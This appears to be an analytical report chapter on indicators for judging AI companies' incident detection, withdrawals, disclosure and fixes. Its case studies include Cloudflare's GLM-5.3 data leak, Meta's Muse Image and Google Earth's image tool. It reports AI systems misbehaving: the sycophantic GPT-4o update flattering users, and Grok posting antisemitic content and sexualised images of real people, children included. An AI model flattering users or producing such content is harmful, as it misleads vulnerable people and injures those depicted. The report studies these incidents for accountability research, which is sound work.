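| Indicator | Formula or scale | Where the data come from | How to make it look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection source | Own monitoring or someone outside; for many incidents, the share found internally | Postmortems, press reports | Publish only the problems that monitoring caught |
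| Time to detect, decide and stop | Hours or days between fixed events | Company logs, public complaints | Start the clock at the first complaint instead of the first harm |
| Exposure | People or answers affected, and their share of the total | Company logs | Count only confirmed cases |
| Warnings overruled | Objections overruled before release ÷ objections raised | Internal documents, leaks, lawsuits | Keep objections out of writing |
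| Notification and disclosure | Time from awareness to notice; questions answered, out of six | Notices, status pages, filings | Publish a vague notice quickly |
| Quality of the postmortem | Checklist | The postmortem | Describe the bug at length and skip the decisions |
| Evidence for the fix | 0 to 4 | Filings, test results | Present installation as proof that the fix works |
| Recurrence | Failures per unit of use after the fix, compared with before | Incident reports, usage data | Define "the same failure" narrowly |
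| Remedy | Harmed people who received a remedy ÷ all harmed people | Claims records, inquiries | Identify few of the people harmed |

### Which indicators regulators use

No regulator scores companies on all nine indicators. Several AI laws set deadlines for reporting an incident. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, examines whether a fix works, whether the defect returns and whether owners get a free remedy. European data-protection authorities ask for the approximate number of people a data breach affected.

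The other indicators come mainly from researchers and engineers. Mumtaz and colleagues, who studied the source of detection in 480 incidents, also looked for signs of preparation. They found no evidence of an incident response plan in 92.7% of the incidents, or of clear responsibility in 91.5%. They propose that companies write such plans, name the people responsible and set triggers for withdrawal in advance. They also propose that outside auditors check the riskiest systems every quarter.

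These percentages are weak evidence that companies were unprepared, because journalists have little reason to mention a response plan. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal in real organisations and leave that to future research.

### Timing measures and their origin in software engineering

The time to stop is the sum of three shorter periods:

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out

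The time from a product's first harmful exposure to its full withdrawal can be divided into three periods. The first ends when someone notices the problem, the second when someone decides to withdraw the product, and the third when nobody can reach the harmful version. In a September 2026 report, OpenAI described a training run that was flagged within 15 minutes but continued for about two and a half hours.

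Software engineers have long used two similar measures, which Google's DORA research programme helped make standard. The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure requiring a rollback or an urgent fix. Recovery time is how long a team takes to restore normal service after a failure. In 2023 DORA narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a release, which excludes those caused by a power cut, for example.

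Recovery time works best as an indicator for failures that are easy to detect. Automatic monitoring usually detects a website outage within minutes, so most of the delay is in the repair. Such monitoring doesn't register a failure when a chatbot flatters a delusional user, because the software is still running normally. For AI products, the time to detect can therefore be much longer than the other two periods, and a company that reports only how fast it reacted can leave out most of the harm.

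The change failure rate counts only failures that lead to a repair, so a company that leaves every faulty version running has a rate of zero. The rate also depends on how a company divides its work. If it makes 50 releases a year and rolls back two, its rate is 4%. If it splits the same work into 250 smaller releases and still rolls back two, the rate falls to 0.8%. Smaller releases make faults easier to trace, but users experience two failures in both cases.

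Averages are also misleading for withdrawals, because most companies have few of them. A company that stopped one faulty product in an hour and another in 13 days has an average of about six and a half days, which describes neither case. Listing each withdrawal separately is better.

### Cloudflare's suspension of GLM-5.3

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs AI models for other businesses through a service called Workers AI. In August 2026 it began offering GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. For almost two weeks, some customers received answers containing text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) explains that a configuration mismatch had triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the model.

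The leak came from the model's working memory, known as the KV cache. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and stores its intermediate results for each one in this cache, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Cloudflare divided the work between two groups of processors. The first read the prompt and filled the cache, and the second used the cache to write the answer. Neither group erased old data between requests. They let new data overwrite it, which is common practice because it saves time.

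Cloudflare let customers send up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group had room for only 681,280. SGLang should have refused any longer request. It marked the request as rejected and replaced it with a one-token placeholder, but the request still went to the second group. The first group had filled only one page of memory, while the second read all the pages reserved for the full prompt, and the remaining pages still held other customers' data. The customer got a fluent answer and the usual success code.

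Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) repeats the main dates from Cloudflare's report, and Cornelißen adds two from SGLang's public records. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | An SGLang user publicly reports the bug, but as nonsense output, not as a leak |
| 27 August | Cloudflare launches GLM-5.3 with too little memory for the longest prompts |
| 8 September, late | Gadi Evron of the security firm Knostic reports the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme |
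| 9 September, 14:00 | Cloudflare makes the model private |
| 9 September, 19:40 | Cloudflare makes the corrected model public again |
| 19 October | SGLang releases the version that Cloudflare recommends |
| 26 October | Cloudflare publishes its report |

Cloudflare learned of the leak from an external report. If the first leak happened on launch day, the time to detect was about 12 days and the total time to stop was about 13 days. Cloudflare made the model private 14 to 20 hours after the report, depending on how late on 8 September it arrived. Its staff reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. The suspension lasted 5 hours and 40 minutes.

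Cloudflare reacted quickly, and reacting faster would have made little difference. If the leaks were spread evenly over the 13 days, an instant response to Evron's report would have prevented roughly seven to ten of them. Earlier detection could have prevented nearly all of them, so a company with this problem needs better monitoring. By contrast, users complained at once about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and OpenAI spent most of the five days deciding on and carrying out the rollback. A company in that position needs someone who can decide sooner.

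#### How many people the leak exposed

Cloudflare counted 155 affected responses, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. It could give this unusually exact figure because it knew which requests could trigger the bug. There is no equivalent list of requests that trigger sycophancy, so the best available figure for GPT-4o is ChatGPT's total number of weekly users, most of whom the update probably didn't harm.

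An exact count of the responses that leaked data may not show how many people were harmed. The 155 responses went to customers who received someone else's data, while the people harmed were those whose data leaked. One response could contain pieces of several customers' requests, and one customer's data could appear in several responses, so the number of people harmed could be higher or lower than 155.

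Exposure also needs a measure of severity, because a leaked shopping list and a leaked medical file each count as one response. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the bug, which lowers the likely damage, but a customer who received private text by accident could still have read or kept it.

### Reporting deadlines

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident are the clearest example of an indicator that regulators have turned into a number:

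| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | None |
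| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours | None |

These deadlines apply to different events. California and New York require reports only of critical safety incidents involving the most capable models. Article 73 covers a wider range of harms, including violations of fundamental rights, but only for high-risk systems. Because the EU has postponed its main rules for such systems, Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

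Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. In California, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company can therefore meet the deadline after missing a problem for months, and one that never looks for problems may never face a deadline. A regulator judging oversight should also ask when the harm began. In the Cloudflare case, such a deadline would have started to run on 8 September at the earliest, when the leak was already about 12 days old.

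A short deadline can pass before a company knows the cause or the number of victims, so Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. It also bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless the provider informs the authorities first. A company that rolls back quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

Outsiders can rarely check whether companies meet these deadlines. Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied Article 73. But these reports go to an authority, not to the press, so the figure shows how little the public can see and is weak evidence about compliance. California's emergency services office only has to produce an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

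### Completeness of disclosure

A simple way to score a public account is to count how many of six details it includes: what went wrong, when it began and ended, how many people it affected, what caused it, what the company changed, and whether the company has told the people affected. The scale is crude because it weights the details equally, but two people scoring the same document should get similar results.

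On the day of the suspension, Cloudflare's public status page reported only "increased errors" with GLM-5.3. *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), a copy of the entry on the outage-tracking site IsDown, classes the incident as minor and gives its length as about 5.8 hours. The notice may have been literally true, since anyone who tried to use the model while it was private would presumably have got an error, but it answered none of the six questions about the leak. Cloudflare would still score very well on a measure that counted only the time to the first notice.

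The full account came 47 days after the suspension. It covers five of the six questions, if giving the number of responses counts as giving the number of people. Digital Matters and Cornelißen both note that Cloudflare did not say whether it had told the affected customers.

Cloudflare had a good reason to wait before publishing the technical details. Other companies ran SGLang in the same way, and a description of the bug could have shown attackers how to extract data from them. Cloudflare published a week after SGLang released the recommended version, on the same day as the SGLang team's own account. This reason did not justify withholding news of the leak from affected customers, because Cloudflare could have told them privately without explaining the bug, and it may have done so. If the data included personal information covered by the GDPR, authorities may also have received a confidential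 notice.

A missing answer on an indicator should count as unknown, not as a failure. Mumtaz and colleagues follow this rule when they code incidents, using a separate category for insufficient evidence. They placed 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which they applied the GDPR in that category. A score with that many unknowns mostly measures how much a company publishes, which is worth knowing, rather than how well it protects people.

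### Warnings overruled and the quality of postmortems

An overruled warning is strong evidence about a company's oversight only when someone identified the specific danger before release, a person with authority knew about it, and the company released the product without addressing it. It is unclear whether the GPT-4o update meets the first condition, because accounts differ on whether staff had identified its sycophancy before release.

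Hindsight makes these cases look clearer than they were. Suppose testers object to 20 of a company's 100 releases, the company overrules them every time, and two of the 20 go badly wrong. Investigators will study those two and find a warning in each, but the company was right to go ahead with the other 18. Judging the company's decisions fairly requires knowing about all 20 objections and how severe the two failures were.

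A low count of overruled warnings can also be a bad sign. If staff expect to be punished for objecting, there will be no warnings to overrule. The count is only useful alongside evidence that staff object and that their objections sometimes stop a release.

Cloudflare's launch is a borderline case, closer to an untested assumption than to an overruled warning. The company knew beforehand that the memory was too small for the longest prompt it permitted, but it assumed that SGLang would return an error for prompts that did not fit. Its tests covered status codes and the speed or streaming of answers, but not whether the answers were right. Checking the answer to one over-long prompt would probably have revealed the problem. The public bug report from July is weaker evidence against Cloudflare because it described nonsense output without mentioning that the output might be someone else's data.

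A good postmortem covers such decisions as well as the bug. It should contain:

- a timeline that starts with the first harm;
- the cause, and the reason why tests and monitoring missed it;
- who decided to release and to withdraw the product, at least by role;
- the changes the company will make, each with a deadline and someone responsible for it.

The last item lets readers check later which promises the company kept, as they partly can with OpenAI's promises of May 2025. Without that check, a polished postmortem can mislead, because good writers can make a poorly run company look thoughtful. Cloudflare's admission that it had known about the mismatch is a good sign, since a company that cared only about its image would have been tempted to blame SGLang alone.

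### Whether the fix works

The evidence for a fix can be scored from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the company or others have shown |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company says only that it has fixed the problem |
| 1 | It explains what it changed |
| 2 | It reports that every affected system has the change |
| 3 | It publishes the results of tests on the original failure |
| 4 | Someone outside has tested the fix independently |

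Waymo's report on its first freeway fix reaches 2. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 reaches 4, although the public has only Anthropic's account of what the outside testers concluded.

Cloudflare's fix scores 2, based on the published details. Cloudflare enlarged the memory to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the longest permitted prompt, and patched SGLang to reject longer requests before any data moves between machines. It also added a check before each launch that compares the memory with the prompt limit. Either of the first two changes should stop this leak, so the repair looks solid. But none of the changes that Digital Matters lists checks whether answers are correct, and the original tests didn't check this either.

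#### How NHTSA judges a recall remedy

NHTSA has more experience with this question than any AI regulator. The manufacturer chooses a remedy without the agency's advance approval and regularly reports how many vehicles have received it. If the agency doubts that the remedy works, it can open a recall query, as it did over Waymo's school bus fix.

In a recall query, investigators look for the same failure in vehicles that have had the repair. They can also demand the manufacturer's data and test repaired vehicles themselves. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to make its Autopilot system better at keeping drivers attentive. NHTSA opened a query four months later, citing its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the new software. It also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily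 reverse it.

A query can end with the agency satisfied, or with a new recall and a better remedy. Manufacturers have a legal incentive to get the repair right, because they must replace a vehicle or refund its price, less depreciation, if they can't repair it adequately within a reasonable time.

The same test could work for other AI products, since it requires only a record of which users have the new version and a way to report failures. For most of these products, though, no agency collects such reports.

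#### Recurrence and remedy

Recurrence should be measured relative to how much a product is used. Suppose a product fails ten times in a million trips before a fix, and twice in 100,000 trips after it. The number of failures has dropped by 80%, but the failure rate has doubled. With so few failures, the increase could be due to chance.

The amount of evidence needed to show that a fix worked depends on the fault. Cloudflare's staff could trigger the leak on demand, so a few over-long prompts would be enough to test the patch. Sycophancy varies from one conversation to the next, so a few good answers are weak evidence that it has been fixed.

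A company can also keep its recurrence count at zero by defining the failure narrowly. Cloudflare's patch has probably ended the failure if it is defined as long prompts reading old memory, but other bugs could bring it back if it is defined as one customer's data reaching another. The SGLang team found a class of such bugs, in which data from a cancelled request arrives late and lands in another request's memory. Cornelißen reports that some corrections were due only in a later version. The broader definition is better for judging governance because a data leak affects the customer whichever bug caused it.

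The usual mistake in measuring remedy is to choose the wrong denominator, the number of people counted as harmed. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, the share of recognised victims who had received compensation overstates the share of all victims compensated if the state had not yet recognised everyone. The right remedy may also be information rather than money. Cloudflare's affected customers mainly needed to know what had leaked so that they could change passwords or warn their own clients.

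### Who can check the figures

Most of these figures come from the company they describe. Outsiders can check some of the dates in the Cloudflare case, because Evron knows when he sent his report and SGLang's code history is public. *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) gives the same date for the alert, but it is a news article based on the company's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. Only someone with access to Cloudflare's logs can check the count of 155.

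Two AI developers have begun to give outsiders that kind of access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

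Such evaluators could compare a company's published timeline with its internal messages and find warnings that never reached a postmortem, if they choose to study this and their agreements cover it. Redactions affect some indicators more than others. A company can redact a technical detail without hiding how long it took to act, but readers can't judge an overruled warning if the warning is blacked out. Agreements with evaluators are also voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline them.

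An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An auditor who picks a few incidents at random and traces each through the logs would learn more than one who reads the company's own list, since the company can omit its worst cases. Companies that only host or build on other people's models, as Cloudflare did with GLM-5.3, fall outside this kind of audit. For outside checks on these companies, the public still depends on customers, journalists and researchers such as Evron.

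## What a single withdrawal reveals about an organisation's oversight

Most people who judge a company's oversight can't see its logs and have only one public event as evidence. For example, Google removed the image tool from Google Earth a day after launch, and people who admire Google and people who distrust it can both explain the removal in a way that fits their view.

### Three explanations of one withdrawal

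One could argue that Google's oversight worked. Testers can't anticipate everything the public will do with a product, so a well-run company watches what happens after release and responds. Google acted within a day, even though it said professionals were finding the tool useful. It had also taken precautions. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes a company statement that the images were watermarked and did not appear to others in the main version of Google Earth.

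A critic would say that Google's review before release failed. By typing a few requests into its own tool, Google could have found the fault on Wednesday instead of Friday. Brumfiel easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on Kharg Island, which has a major Iranian oil terminal. On this view, the speed of the withdrawal counts against Google, because if strangers can find a fault within hours, a tester could probably have found it in an afternoon.

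Google may have removed the tool because investigators, journalists and a nuclear-security expert had publicly condemned it. If so, the removal shows only that Google reacts to embarrassment, and a fault might have stayed in place for months if the people it harmed couldn't attract public attention.

All three can be right. Google's testers could have missed an obvious fault, outsiders could have raised the alarm, and the staff who heard it could have responded well. Four facts help to settle how much truth there is in each explanation:

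- Who noticed first. If the company's own monitoring found the problem before anyone complained, outside pressure can't explain much.
- Whether the harm was foreseeable. If it was, the company can't put the release down to bad luck.
- Whether managers overruled a warning. If they did, the company knew about the danger and accepted it.
- Whether the promised changes held. If the same kind of failure returns, the company may have ended the bad publicity without fixing the cause. It can take months to find out.

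It is unclear who first noticed the problem with Google Earth. Google said it had "seen" people sharing screenshots, but van Ess and others were publishing their own tests at the same time. There is much more evidence on whether Google could have foreseen the harm.

### Foreseeable harm in Google Earth and Instagram

To limit hindsight bias, the test should be whether someone described the harm before launch in enough detail for the company to act on it.

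Google's tool fails this test. Early in the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran, fake satellite images of a damaged American base in Bahrain appeared in Iranian media. Brumfiel reports that they seemed to combine Google Earth pictures with Google's AI. Someone had probably used two Google products for this kind of forgery, then, before Google combined them in one tool. Google also skipped a staged rollout. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, announced that the tool was available worldwide that day to everyone using Google Earth on the web. Google's instructions, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, warned users that the feature was unfinished, but people who see a screenshot on social media don't see that warning.

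Google could argue, much as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that its tool added little, but the argument is weaker for Google Earth. The Map Room's *Google Earth Goes Nano Bananas* (2026) quotes Van Ess as writing that a forger had previously needed only a screenshot, a second browser tab and some patience. Yet convenience matters when the harm depends on how many fakes people make, and researchers use Google Earth to check whether other pictures are real. Google seems to have accepted this last point, since it added a note to its launch post acknowledging that "people uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world".

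Meta had even clearer notice. On 7 July 2026 it released Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let users put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture by naming the account. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), account holders had to opt out, and Meta didn't notify them when someone used their likeness. Four and a half months earlier, 61 data-protection authorities had published the *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* (2026), which raised concerns about AI systems that depict identifiable people "without their knowledge and consent", particularly on social media. Meta's feature closely matched that description. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, had signed the statement.

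In its defence, Meta said that it had built in protections against sexual and defamatory images, the authorities' main concerns. But it had done nothing about the missing consent. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA and the campaign group Public Citizen also objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful" about the next steps. Meta removed the feature on 10 July. According to the timestamps in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), it had lasted three days and less than five hours, not the week that Stan reported.

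The two companies made different kinds of mistake. Google's tool produced images on harmful topics even though Google said it prevented them, so more testing would have helped. Meta's feature worked as designed, and testing wasn't needed to discover a default setting that the company had chosen on purpose. It would be more useful to know who approved the default and whether Meta's privacy staff objected, but neither answer is public.

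Outside pressure explains Meta's withdrawal better than Google's, and Meta largely acknowledged this when it said, "We've heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark". Meta didn't mention the pictures people had already made in that statement. Opting out did not remove them, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026).

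Anyone who wants to judge a withdrawal should save the company's pages early, because the company may edit them. Meta announced the removal in a note on its original launch post, where it also acknowledged editing the rest of the post to match. PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* reports that there was no separate announcement. Instagram's original promise that people would "have control over how their content is used" survives in news reports such as Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*.

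### Grok: three failures in eight months

A single withdrawal can't show whether a company learned from it. The Grok chatbot has a longer record. xAI explained each failure and promised changes, and then Grok failed again. Grok replies to users publicly from its own account on X, Elon Musk's social network.

#### May 2025: an unauthorised change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The following evening, xAI published a statement saying that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the statement. According to The Decoder, xAI restored the previous prompt, which makes this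 a rollback in the strict sense.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three promises the company made. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, since the person responsible had got around the existing review. It would also set up a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

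xAI had reason to expect this failure. In February it had blamed an employee, formerly of OpenAI, for another unapproved change to the prompt, which had briefly made Grok ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. So the company had known for three months that one person could change what Grok told the public.

#### July 2025: antisemitic posts

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds Grok its instructions, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's replies. xAI said the update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts (quoted in Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

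xAI appears to have kept its promise to publish the prompts, but publication was a weak safeguard against this fault. If the old instructions came in through other code, someone reading the main prompt on GitHub might not have seen them.

xAI's promise of stricter review was less effective. The company did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so either someone reviewed it and missed the old instructions, or nobody reviewed it. But xAI had promised only to control employees' edits to the prompt, so it may have kept that promise without controlling another kind of change that could have the same result.

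The monitoring team should have made the most difference, because the fault began at 11 p.m. and a night shift exists to catch such faults. But Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's account said xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's millions of users for helping it identify problems quickly. The team may have had less than 16 hours to react, because the first offensive post may have come well after the update. It may also have raised the alarm without getting public credit. Still, nothing xAI published suggests that the team noticed the problem first.

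The company's explanations also point to different repairs. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. xAI then blamed the old instructions, and said it had deleted them and restructured the whole system "to prevent further abuse". On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). All of these explanations could be true, since a model that has absorbed antisemitic text may need little prompting to produce more. Musk's 12 July comment may also have been about a wider problem rather than this incident. But if the model itself was at fault, deleting the old instructions would not have removed its tendency to produce such text.

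#### January 2026: sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results. X first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of criticism. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X threatened to suspend users who asked for illegal images but announced no change to Grok.

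Government pressure then grew quickly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. Around that deadline, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started another and urged xAI to "take immediate action", according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Several other countries blocked Grok or opened inquiries.

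On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

The January restrictions are the clearest example of a withdrawal forced from outside. X first defended the product, then restricted it in steps as regulators became involved. The geographic limit also applies only where the law bans such images, though a fake nude harms a woman just as much in a country without such a law. In X's favour, the ban on editing photos applied everywhere, and engineers may have been working on it before the regulators wrote.

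The restrictions did not fully work. The Washington Times (2026) wrote on 15 January that, according to multiple reports, Grok was still undressing people in images. Reuters found that it produced sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October, but it is not yet known how well they work.

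Whether xAI broke its July promises depends on how broadly one defines the failure. The fairer definition is that Grok publishes harmful material before anyone at xAI stops it, because xAI chose to let Grok post in public without a person checking first. By that definition, January was the third failure in eight months. On a narrower definition nothing recurred, because the January images had nothing to do with old instructions. But in July xAI had also said that it was acting to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", so it apparently had a way to check posts before they appeared, and used it for the kind of harm that had just embarrassed it.

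#### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. If that team was also the promised monitoring team, it could not have been on duty day and night, because three people working 40 hours each cover only 120 of the 168 hours in a week. xAI may have staffed the monitoring separately.

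Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in its review because Grok is either part of X or a related system. X may disagree, and the European Commission has not finished its investigation. If Vergnolle is right, X's review omitted Grok entirely rather than just underestimating its danger.

Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, as British law requires. The answer would show whether a review took place, and Ofcom can demand the documents. But nine months after Ofcom opened the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contained no findings on Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

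### GPT-4o, Grok and Meta compared

The table applies the four questions, and the time to stop, to OpenAI's sycophantic update and to the Grok and Meta cases.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to stop | Foreseeable? | Warning overruled? | Did the promised changes hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers had doubts before release; users complained at once | About 5 days | Yes; a competitor had tested for sycophancy since 2022 | Yes, though accounts differ on how specific it was | Partly |
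| Grok, May 2025 | Users, as far as is known | Unknown | Yes; a similar change in February | Unknown | Prompts published; review and monitoring did not prevent the July failure |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users, by xAI's own account | At most 16 hours | Partly; the May failure had exposed weak control over changes | Unknown | Not against other harmful posts; unknown for the old instructions |
| Grok, January 2026 | Users and the press | More than two weeks, and then incompletely | Yes; Grok's earlier failures were public, and so was the misuse of such tools | Unknown | Not at first; unknown since October |
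| Meta, July 2026 | Users, unions and campaigners | About 3 days | Yes; 61 authorities had warned about such images | Unknown | Meta promised only the removal |

Review before release looks poor in every case, but the cases differ more in what happened afterwards. OpenAI decided to roll back within days, without a regulator's intervention, and then published a detailed account that outsiders could use against it. Meta acted a little faster, but its job was much simpler because it only had to switch off one feature. xAI stopped the July posts fastest of all but has the worst record of preventing the next failure, which suggests that the speed of a withdrawal is a poor guide to whether a company has learned anything.

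The column on overruled warnings is the most likely to mislead. OpenAI has the only "yes" because it disclosed its testers' doubts and its employees talked to reporters. Someone at xAI or Meta may have objected far more strongly. Treating "unknown" as "no" would penalise OpenAI for being more open.

### Why counting withdrawals misleads

It is tempting to judge a company by its number of withdrawals. But the number depends on at least four things:

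public withdrawals = faults released × share noticed × share acted on × share made public

Carelessness raises the count only through the first of these, while the other three tend to rise when a company is careful and open.

Suppose a careful company releases products with 10 serious faults. It notices eight, withdraws the product each time and announces six of the withdrawals. A careless company releases products with 40 serious faults, notices 10 and withdraws the product for five of them, and the public hears about two of those withdrawals. The careful company has three times as many publicly known withdrawals, but it has left only two faults in use, compared with the careless company's 35.

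The numbers are invented, but the same effect may partly explain why publicly traded companies had most of the recalls in Lee and colleagues' study of AI medical devices. Unannounced fixes are even harder to count. During its investigation of X, Ofcom discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornographic posts that X was supposed to block. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and the public knows about the fix only because Ofcom mentioned it on its case page.

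Company size also distorts the count of withdrawals. A company that releases a hundred features a year will probably withdraw more of them than one that releases five. Dividing by the number of releases helps, but it doesn't account for faults that nobody noticed.

A count of faults is more useful when split by severity and by who found them. If a company reports more minor faults that it found itself, and outsiders expose fewer serious ones, its oversight is probably improving even if the total has gone up.

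### What predicts product recalls

Management researchers have studied the same problem in cars and medical products, where public records go back decades. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies had more recalls when they paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options. An option gains value when the share price rises, but its holder can't lose more than the option is worth when the price collapses, which gives a chief executive a reason to take risks, including with safety.

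In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), Wowak, Ball and colleagues analysed 4,271 recalls by 92 medical product companies. Companies with women on the board recalled the most dangerous products about 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards. They also announced more than twice as many recalls for minor defects, where managers have the most freedom not to act. The study can't prove that the directors caused the difference, because companies that appoint women may differ in other ways. But it suggests that companies that recall more products can also be quicker to act on serious defects.

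The timing of a recall also depends on factors other than when the company found the fault. Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) found in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* that carmakers took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Severe problems may need more investigation, and managers may dread announcing them. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) studied nearly five decades of car recalls in *Hiding in the Herd* and found that almost three-quarters came in clusters, shortly after another recall. The share price of the company that went first fell up to 67% more than the share prices of those that followed. Some managers may therefore have delayed a recall until a competitor announced one.

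*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) has the most relevant result for Grok. Carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from government-required ones, judging by how many required recalls they had later. Haunschild and Rhee think that companies investigate less deeply when a recall is forced on them. Another possible explanation is that companies with good safety staff both recall early and have fewer problems later. On either explanation, a company that withdraws a product only under pressure is more likely to have further problems, and xAI's record fits that pattern.

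All of this research has limits when applied to AI. A car recall requires parts, garages and letters to owners, but a company can withdraw a chatbot feature in minutes. The carmakers and medical companies also had to report their recalls to an agency. No agency keeps a complete list of AI withdrawals, so nobody can yet repeat these studies on AI companies.

### Whether blame discourages withdrawals

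If the public treats every withdrawal as a scandal, managers may learn to leave faulty products running. When several carmakers issue recalls in a cluster, the first one's share price falls further than the others', which suggests that managers are right to fear the reaction. A company could also make corrections without announcing them, or describe a withdrawal as routine maintenance. Outsiders would then lose much of the evidence they rely on.

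But blame is also one of the main reasons companies withdraw products. Meta kept its Instagram feature until the criticism became intense. X first blamed users, then restricted Grok after regulators in several countries had stepped in. If critics had kept quiet to encourage responsible behaviour, both products would probably have stayed as they were for longer.

A manager deciding whether to withdraw a product compares the blame for withdrawing it with the blame for leaving it up. Critics can make withdrawal the easier choice by condemning the release and any delay but not the withdrawal itself. SAG-AFTRA did this with Meta's AI image feature, which it called "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment" before the removal. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that, after the removal, a spokesperson still called the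 feature unwise but said of the decision to remove it, "It is the responsible thing to do." Investors seem able to make the same distinction, since Eilert and colleagues found that the stock market punished carmakers for delay. Regulators can make it too, by reducing a fine when a company finds and reports its own fault.

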